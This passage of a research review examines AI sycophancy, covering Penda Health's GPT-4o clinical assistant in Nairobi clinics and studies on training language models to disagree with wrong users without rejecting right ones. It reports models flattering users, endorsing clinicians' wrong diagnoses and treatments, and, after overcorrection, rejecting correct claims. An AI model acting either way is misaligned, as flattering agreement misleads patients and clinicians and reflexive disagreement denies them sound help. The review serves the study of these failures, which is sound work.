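A chatbot that always agrees can also do harm, but counting changed answers won't detect it. If a participant's diagnosis is wrong and the chatbot agrees with it, she keeps the diagnosis and becomes more confident in it. The researchers worry that someone in this position might delay seeing a doctor.

Sorting the studies by what they measured makes the main gap clear.

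| Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Justified reliance on an AI's recommendation, and ratings of the devil's advocate |
| Lee and colleagues | Liking (satisfaction) and a part of trust (fairness) |
| Han and Martelaro | Liking (enjoyment), reconsideration and changes to a proposal |
| Hall and Hart | Liking, felt learning and engagement |
| Cheng and colleagues | Liking (preference) and trust (confidence in the AI) |
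| Experiments described by PsyPost | Liking (enjoyment), a part of trust (perceived bias) and certainty |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Reliance, without scoring whether it was justified |

Only Chiang and colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate helped people rely on advice when they should, and that advice came from an AI system other than the devil's advocate. The evidence that people dislike being challenged is much stronger than the evidence on whether it makes them more accurate.

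Designers can't use trust as a substitute for accuracy, because people trust an assistant partly for agreeing with them. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which mental health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw an AI's recommendation. They rated the recommendation as more trustworthy when it matched their own diagnosis. So even an assistant that challenged only wrong diagnoses would probably lose some trust at first.

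It could regain that trust if doctors later learned that its objections were right. A devil's advocate is much less likely to, because its objections are right only as often as the people it opposes are wrong. A doctor who saw it raise embolism at every visit would soon have good reason to ignore it.

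## A Kenyan clinic assistant that warns only when it finds a problem

AI Consult, an assistant at a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, checks every patient's record but interrupts the clinician only when it rates a problem as serious, unlike a devil's advocate, who objects to everything. Penda Health, the social enterprise that runs the clinics, developed it with its electronic records supplier, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

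Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and one year of supervised practice and usually works without a doctor. Michigan Public (2026) describes how one clinical officer, Njeri, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home, and she credits AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. This one case doesn't show how often the tool interrupts clinicians who are right.

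### Why Penda stopped waiting for clinicians to ask

In the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that its use rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Some clinicians said they used it only for complex or ambiguous cases, and the researchers concluded that overconfidence kept people from asking for advice that could have helped them. A button is therefore a poor defence against anchoring, because a clinician who has settled on the wrong diagnosis sees no reason to click it.

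In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians did click. They found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' initial notes, and the advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of these (22%). The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice appeared in the final record in 67 of them (58%).

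These figures are partly misleading in suggesting that clinicians followed bad advice more readily than good. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that most involved omissions, such as the assistant endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" that advice by changing nothing, so the error is closer to sycophancy than to a harmful challenge.

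### Green, yellow and red

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Penda introduced in January 2025, which runs without the clinician having to press a button. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. Whenever the clinician fills in one of these and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The prompt summarises relevant clinical guidelines and gives examples of problems at each level of severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

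| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell she can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up she must view and acknowledge before continuing |

Only red interrupts her. She can acknowledge a red warning and change nothing, so she keeps the final say.

Penda had considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and were uncomfortable taking it back. The British GPs who saw a list of diagnoses late were similarly slow to change their minds. Checking each field separately gets feedback to the clinician sooner, but she still enters a diagnosis before the model comments on it.

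The model's input includes that diagnosis and her description of the symptoms, so its assessment is not independent of hers. If she has anchored on a chest infection and leaves a swollen leg out of her notes, the model can't flag the swelling as evidence against her diagnosis.

Penda set the thresholds mainly by rewording the prompt. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger red because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered red very often. These gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed the clinics' practice too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Testers also found that acknowledging one red warning could set off a check of an unfinished section, which then produced another red warning. Clinicians kept pausing in case a warning was coming, until the designers added the green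 tick.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without. A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

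The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March. The number needed to treat is how many visits must use the tool to avoid one error. The last column is a rough calculation from the two before it.

| Type of error | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to treat | Implied error rate, without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11.3 | 28%, 19% |
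| Investigations | 10% (1% to 19%) | 27.8 | 35%, 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18.1 | 35%, 29% |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 13.9 | 57%, 49% |

By the physicians' standard, then, clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits.

Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. If the tool prevents one diagnostic error every 18 visits, each error avoided takes roughly an hour of extra clinician time, though using the tool in those visits would also prevent some errors of other kinds.

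Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Only about 39% of patients answered these questions. Patients' behaviour is also a doubtful guide to the quality of care. Those whose medication the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they were content to get the drugs they wanted.

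Penda and OpenAI ran the study together. OpenAI paid for it, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Those physicians didn't know who had the tool, which left less room for favouritism, but they often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the diagnosis was wrong was only modestly better than chance (κ = 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference rather than create one. A bigger problem is that the physicians saw only the records, not the patients, so they could have mistaken better notes for better care.

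### Do the colours pick out the errors?

Korom and colleagues checked this by comparing the physicians' ratings with the last colour the tool gave each part of the visit. They could include clinicians who didn't have the tool because it still ran in "shadow mode" during their visits, recording its warnings without displaying them.

| Error rate by final colour | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
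| History-taking | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

Diagnoses with a final rating of red were more than twice as likely to contain an error as those that ended in green. For investigations, the colour made no significant difference, so the final ratings were no more informative than those of an assistant that objects by reflex. Even among diagnoses, the physicians found no error in more than half of the cases that ended in red, and they found errors in a fifth of those that ended in green.

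The warnings may have been more selective when they first appeared. When a clinician corrected a real mistake, the red warning would usually turn yellow or green, so the warnings that stayed red would include a larger share that clinicians had good reason to reject.

At the start of the study, at least one category was red the first time the tool checked it in 45% of visits. That is a lot of interruptions, but perhaps not too many given how many errors the physicians found.

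Penda's staff filed 12 reports of harm or possible harm during the study. In three visits where clinicians did not have the tool, it had generated red warnings they could not see, which might have prevented the lapse in care. One of these patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died. In three visits with the tool, clinicians missed or did not follow warnings that would probably have prevented or reduced harm. One of these patients, an infant with low oxygen, died during the first month, when red warnings did not appear reliably. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

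### Warning fatigue

People who get too many irrelevant warnings begin to dismiss them without much thought. This is called *warning fatigue* or alert fatigue. Hospital software that warns about drug doses, allergies and interactions has had this problem for years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of such alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts.

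Prescribers often override even the most serious drug warnings. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts classed as very severe. Nearly half the alerts involved the same combination of two types of blood thinner. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, so most prescribers seem to have had good reason to override the alerts.

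A doctor who overrides a warning may still act on it. The Saudi doctors' most common explanation for overriding an alert was that they would monitor the patient as it recommended.

Clinicians may dismiss useful warnings along with the rest, as Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) point out in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of US primary care, prescribers accepted only 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts, even though the system had screened out many unimportant ones. The researchers examined 496 overrides by the prescribers who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2% appropriate, which leaves nearly a third that were not. If mistakes are uncommon, even a fairly accurate system will produce mostly false alarms, and clinicians will learn to click past them.

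AI Consult's warnings had little effect at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category was still red. This share started at 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the warnings. Penda reviewed the red warnings, found them generally sound and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on them. Colleagues coached each other, clinical leaders discussed real cases, and clinicians learned their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

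The reduction in diagnostic errors followed a similar pattern. It was 6% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 16% afterwards. The campaign may not explain all of this improvement, because Penda was also fixing slow responses and improving the prompts during that month. The main results therefore apply to the tool combined with training, monitoring and peer pressure, and a clinic that only installed the software might see much less benefit.

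The monitoring has a drawback too. A clinician who knows her managers count unresolved red warnings has a reason to change her plan or notes even when she thinks the warning is wrong. This could raise the backfire rate while making the left-in-red rate look better.

People generally enjoy chatbots that agree with them more than ones that challenge them, but these clinicians were positive about AI Consult. All 36 who answered an anonymous survey said it improved the quality of their care, though 21 others with the tool did not reply. Some respondents complained about too many prompts or shifting recommendations. One said it kept giving red warnings about injections even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

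### Learning, or writing for the tool?

The share of visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it, for whom the tool ran in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues believe that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The difference between the groups gives this explanation some support, because if Penda had only made the thresholds more lenient, the rate should have fallen in both.

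But clinicians may also have learned what to write in their notes. A missing temperature triggers a red warning even if the clinician took it and only forgot to record it. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without, although clinicians with the tool had written longer notes from the start.

Another hint comes from the language models that rated the records alongside the physicians in Korom and colleagues' study. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the gap may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to improve it. After weeks of satisfying one OpenAI model, clinicians may have written notes that another would rate highly.

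Better records and better care are hard to separate, because a clinician who has to enter a temperature will usually take it. The physicians also found fewer incorrect main diagnoses and fewer inappropriate medications among clinicians with the tool, so the improvement went beyond record-keeping. The clinicians probably learned something, but we can't tell how much from the red rate.

A study in Nigeria gives more reason for caution. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics examine 660 patients, draft a care plan for each, and revise it after reading a language model's feedback. A physician then examined and treated each patient before rating both versions of the plan without being told which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated the plans from the written records.

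| Who rated the plans | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from records (59 patients) | 63% | −15.8 points |
| Treating physicians (same 59 patients) | 93% | −3.6 points, not significant |
| Treating physicians (450 patients) | 64% | −0.9 points, not significant |

The academics who had read about the patients saw a clear improvement, while the people who had examined the patients saw little or none. The academics may have been right, since they had more training and the disagreement came largely from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose treatment might help only later. But laboratory tests didn't show much benefit either. The feedback led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests and more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they didn't detect significantly more disease.

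The health workers were also poor at choosing which advice to take. They followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the treating physician's and 34% of those that would have taken it further away. Yet in 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care.

These results may not carry over to Penda. The Nigerian model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient without grading them by urgency, and the health workers were drafting plans for many patients they would normally have referred to a physician. Penda could test learning more directly by hiding the warnings from clinicians who had used them for months and sending in actors trained to play patients. If those clinicians still asked better questions and made fewer mistakes than colleagues who had never had the tool, they would have learned more than how to write notes.

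### A randomised trial with patients' outcomes

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether the tool helped patients. Between April and July 2025, they randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

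Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The difference probably reversed after adjustment because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients with the tool and 9% of those without.

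The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more failure per 1,000 patients.

As in Nigeria, the records improved more clearly than anything else. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis appropriate when the clinician had the tool (odds ratio 1.74), with similar results for treatment plans. But the tool made no significant difference to whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly for fever or to how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition.

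The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. The model cost about four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

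An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, so they dismissed it outright much less often than doctors typically override drug alerts. But the panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about the advice unjustified, so it must have faulted many clinicians who followed at least part of it.

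Advice to check a child's oxygen level can be safe and appropriate even if the clinician already has the right diagnosis, so the 91.8% is not the share of warnings that caught a mistake.

### Looking for anchoring in the same records

Neither the 2025 study nor the trial measured anchoring. A red warning might correct a diagnosis that the clinician had stuck to, but it might equally fill a gap in her knowledge or remind her to take a temperature. The researchers counted the errors that remained at the end of a visit, so their results don't show how many wrong diagnoses the warnings corrected or how many right ones they made wrong.

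Penda's software already saves much of the data needed to find out, including what the clinician had entered before each check, the model's response and the final version. Physicians could judge the diagnosis before and after each red warning, ideally using later test results as well as the notes, to calculate a correction rate and a backfire rate. The shadow-mode visits would show how often clinicians change a diagnosis without seeing a warning. To look for anchoring, researchers could compare visits where the main complaint already names a disease with visits where it lists only symptoms, as Ly and colleagues did with triage notes.

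## Training language models to disagree with wrong users

The Kenyan assistant's early advice sometimes endorsed a clinician's mistakes. A developer could respond by training the underlying model to disagree more often. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this. Most make models give in less to users who are wrong, but many also make models less willing to accept a correction from a user who is right.

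### Why models learn to agree

Sycophancy became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model was flattering users, validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update in advance seemed to like it, but their approval was a poor way to detect a model that had learned to please users.

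Developers usually train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good responses (*supervised fine-tuning*), then on preferences. In the preference stage, people compare pairs of responses, a second program learns to predict their choices as a numerical reward, and the developers adjust the model towards responses with high rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this last step, in which

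new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward).

The number β measures how strongly training pushes a model towards high-reward responses. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every response that agrees earns one point more than every response that corrects it. Training with β = 1 would raise the agreement rate to 40%, and β = 2 would raise it to 65%. With strong training, agreement can increase even when corrections earn more on average, if a few agreeing responses earn very high rewards. The researchers propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. Penalizing all agreement would teach a model to oppose correct users as well, so a developer would need to know which users were wrong.

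In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people tended to prefer agreement, but fairly weakly, in three sets of human preference data. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points of comparisons in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, people favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from the public, and the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in a dataset designed to represent diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even deserved agreement could teach a model to associate agreeing in general with reward.

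Preference training may not be the main cause of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since a model can become agreeable early in training and a badly chosen reward can then make it more so.

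Removing sycophantic examples from the training data is unlikely to solve the problem completely. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers trained models on preference data written by pairs of other models. No single example contained sycophantic agreement, but how sycophantic a trained model became still depended strongly on the relative sycophancy of the two models that wrote its data. Filtering the data didn't help unless the researchers discarded a large part of it.

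### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

A model may change its answer after an objection because it is giving in or because the user has given it a good reason. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-turn test to distinguish these cases. The model first answers a question on its own. If the answer is right, the user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" The rate of *unsupported yielding* is the share of right answers that the model then abandons. If the first answer is wrong, the model gets a passage of evidence for the right one. The rate of *rational updating* is the share of wrong answers that it then corrects. These rates are much like the backfire rate and the correction rate, except that the user is challenging the model.

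The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On average, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure, while Qwen3-8B, the most resistant, abandoned 17.1%. All four corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers when the evidence was presented as a "reference note", but these rates fell by 7 to 15 percentage points when the same passage was presented as the user's own claim. Such models might therefore give less weight to a genuine finding typed in by a doctor than to the same finding in a textbook extract.

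Ma and colleagues then trained each model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They trained one version on pairs that favoured keeping right answers under pressure, a second on pairs that favoured accepting evidence, and a third on both sets. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with evidence presented as a reference note. A good method would lower yielding to pressure and raise updating on evidence.

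| Change in percentage points | Yielding, trained against pressure only | Updating, trained against pressure only | Yielding, trained on both | Updating, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Maths problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

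The trade-off is clearest in fact-checking. Training the model to resist pressure made it yield less, but reduced its ability to use evidence by far more. The share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing the evidence fell 54 points, from about 80% to roughly a quarter. The same training improved both behaviours on obscure facts, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Across the four models, training against pressure alone reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but made updating worse in nine of those 12. The other four combinations all involved Qwen3-8B, which yielded more after the training. Training on both sets of examples worked better, but still failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16. Supervised fine-tuning produced similar trade-offs, as did *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, without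 retraining it.

To explain this, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that contributed most to each behaviour. On the questions about misconceptions, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for yielding were also among the 50 most important for updating. The same was true of 26 to 35 of the top 50 *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. If a model uses many of the same parts for yielding and updating, suppressing one is likely to affect the other. The researchers tried to steer the two separately by removing what their activity patterns had in common. The number of settings that improved updating without increasing yielding rose, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36.

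The updating test is also limited because its evidence always supported the right answer. A model that believed anything labelled as a reference note would get a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test false or conflicting evidence.

### Room to reason

In *Room to Reconsider*, Ook Lee (2026) argues that the tension comes partly from testing models that can't finish their reasoning. Lee gave four small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could then write a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) before giving a final answer.

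| Model and questions | Longest reply | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
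| Qwen3-4B, science | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

Longer replies greatly increased corrections but had little effect on how often models abandoned right answers. The objection contained no information, so the corrections came from the models' own work. However, the models gave their first answers without written reasoning, so much of the improvement may come from letting them work through the question for the first time. A polite request to check the answer might have worked as well.

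Lee also tested whether the same internal tendency leads models both to correct wrong answers and to abandon right ones. Lee trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, which wrong answers the model would correct. With short replies, the same classifier helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, even after accounting for the model's confidence. With long replies, it added nothing. This suggests that a model limited to short replies has a general tendency, stronger at some times than others, to change its answer whether or not the answer is right, while a model with room to reason changes its answer for reasons that depend more on the question.

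The two papers mostly test different conditions.

| | Ma and colleagues | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge to a right answer | Suggests a wrong answer | Suggests no answer |
| Challenge to a wrong answer | Supplies evidence | Same bare objection |
| Main comparison | Before and after training | Short and long replies |

Ma and colleagues use "updating" to mean accepting outside evidence, while Lee measured how well a model finds its own mistakes. A model could get better at one and worse at the other. Lee didn't train any models to resist pressure, and the steering tests don't support the idea that a model can be made to resist it without also making fewer corrections. In Qwen3-4B, steering cut the rate of abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%. Those tests allowed no reasoning, so they don't show whether steering would be more selective with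 longer replies.

The papers differ over the explanation. If Lee is right, some of the overlap that Ma and colleagues found could come from measuring models as they answered without reasoning. Their evidence that the activity patterns for yielding and updating point in similar directions is also weaker than it looks. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Lee got 0.785 from a comparable measurement, but withdrew it after finding that randomly shuffled labels gave 0.6 to 0.9. The overlap in neurons does not depend on that measure, although some of those neurons may respond to any second message. Retesting the trained models with short and long replies would show how much of the trade-off remains when a model can reason.

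Reasoning doesn't always make a model selective about which arguments it accepts. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning resisted most of a clinician's good arguments as well as the bad ones. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) is more encouraging, because reasoning protected models' correct answers more than their incorrect ones. Models still gave up some correct answers, and reasoning could mask the remaining sycophancy.

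### Telling a model to disagree

The easiest remedy to apply is a *system prompt*, a standing instruction that the developer gives the model before a conversation starts. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two such prompts on frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* One prompt told the model to reflect, and the other told it to disagree assertively. They gave the models suggested answers, half of them wrong, and attributed them either to the user or to a trusted source such as an expert, a textbook or a software tool. Both prompts mentioned only the user, not the other sources.

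The prompts made models less likely to adopt the user's suggestions, but also less likely to adopt the trusted source's. The two effects were strongly correlated (0.87). Telling the models to be wary of the user apparently made them less responsive to new information in general. In an emergency department, the same instruction could make an assistant discount a laboratory result along with the doctor's hunch.

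These researchers argue that factual sycophancy comes mostly from giving a user's word too much weight as evidence. In their experiments, models followed false claims from an apparently credible source more often than the same claims from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer, so that there was no user to please, made little difference. In each of two smaller models, the researchers also found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy. Setting these to zero reduced sycophancy and left general abilities nearly intact, but the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions from reliable sources.

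Other prompts have had smaller or mixed effects. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, and found no measurable effect on either kind of change, at least with short replies. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy reduced by up to 6.5 points the rate at which models replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one. In some cases, though, the models replaced more of their correct answers with expressions of uncertainty. A test that counted only wrong answers would record this as an improvement, even though a doctor who needed a clear second opinion would no longer get it.

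### Training on right users as well as wrong ones

If every user in the training examples is wrong, a model can get a perfect score by always disagreeing, without checking any facts. Pairing each wrong user with a right one prevents this, because a model that always agrees or always disagrees will be wrong about one user in every pair. For example, the preferred response corrects a user who says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and agrees with one who says that it is Canberra.

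In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) trained two models on pairs like these, which cut sycophancy by 93% in one and 46% in the other. Pandey's other experiments suggest that models often have the information they need to disagree only when the user is wrong. In twelve open models, many of the same attention heads were active when the model judged an isolated false statement and when a user pressed it to agree with one. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B hardly changed its accuracy on isolated statements, but its judgement no longer stopped it from agreeing with users, and its sycophancy rate rose from 28% to 81%.

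*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion kept more of their right answers but largely lost the ability to accept correct ones from others. Models trained only to accept persuasion had the opposite problem. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of good and bad attempts at persuasion. Ma and colleagues had a less favourable result, as their combined training still failed in seven of 16 combinations.

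In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model's reasoning as well as its final answers. Their method, SMART, explores several lines of reasoning for each question, rewards each step that makes the correct answer more certain, and then trains the model on those steps. Beigi and colleagues argue that earlier remedies often overcorrect, producing models that reject users' correct statements and defend their own wrong answers. They report that SMART improved truthfulness by 32% to 46% across tests in which users challenged a right answer or asserted something false. The user is wrong in both situations, so these figures don't measure how readily the model accepts a valid correction.

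SMART and balanced pairs both need questions with known answers. A country's capital is easy to check, but a breathless patient's diagnosis may remain uncertain for days. Training on an even split of right and wrong users might also teach a model to expect far more user errors than it will meet. For example, the emergency doctors who passed over embolism were nearly always right.

### Models that oppose correct users

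*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives a simple example of the opposite failure. A user says that 18 − 12 = 6, and the model replies that the answer is 5. The researchers call this *incorrect disagreement*. This failure is easy to overlook because most sycophancy tests never include a user who is right.

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) measured sycophancy by having different users take opposite sides of 25 topics. For example, one user told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the Earth was flat, another said it was round, and each asked whether the model agreed. Buchan then used activation steering to push the model away from agreement.

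The steering worked well on matters of taste. Before steering, the model often agreed both that cats were better than dogs and that dogs were better than cats, and steering nearly eliminated this. But it also reduced agreement with well-established facts, including that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism, by 20%. The model already rejected the false versions almost every time, so a test with only false statements would not have detected this harm.

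Among statements that the model had initially accepted about equally often, steering reduced agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but by 14% on established facts. The intervention was therefore closer to a general push towards "no", with a weaker effect on firmly held answers, than to a targeted fix. Buchan also found that the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently, although steering affected both. The experiment used one small model and short yes-or-no questions, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

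Testing both sides of a question can also show that a model is not being sycophantic. Llama agreed 90% of the time with users who said books were better than films, but it usually disagreed with users who preferred films.

Some models reject correct claims without any steering. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, asked models to judge claims about cause and effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, rejected 60% of the valid claims about simple associations, a failure Chang calls the "Skepticism Trap". Leading models were nearly perfect at rejecting invalid claims, so a test without valid ones would not have revealed the problem.

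The results from Shapira, Cheng and Orgad imply something similar for a much newer model. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions and 27% of those from trusted sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half the suggestions were right, so a perfectly selective model would have adopted 50%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic, but it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct suggestions from trusted sources. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the wrong ones from those sources.

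### Why a benchmark needs users who are right

An assistant that always disagrees would get a perfect score on a benchmark that includes only users who are wrong and gives a point for each disagreement. The table compares four hypothetical assistants on that benchmark and on two others that also reward agreement with users who are right.

| Assistant | Disagrees when user is wrong | Disagrees when user is right | Score, all users wrong | Score, half wrong | Score, 10% wrong |
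|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Always disagrees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Disagrees at random | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 42% |
| Selective | 80% | 10% | 80% | 85% | 89% |

An even split of right and wrong users reveals all three assistants that ignore the facts. But when only a tenth of users are wrong, which may be realistic for experts, the assistant that always agrees scores slightly higher than the selective one. No single score works for every setting, so a test should report the second and third columns separately.

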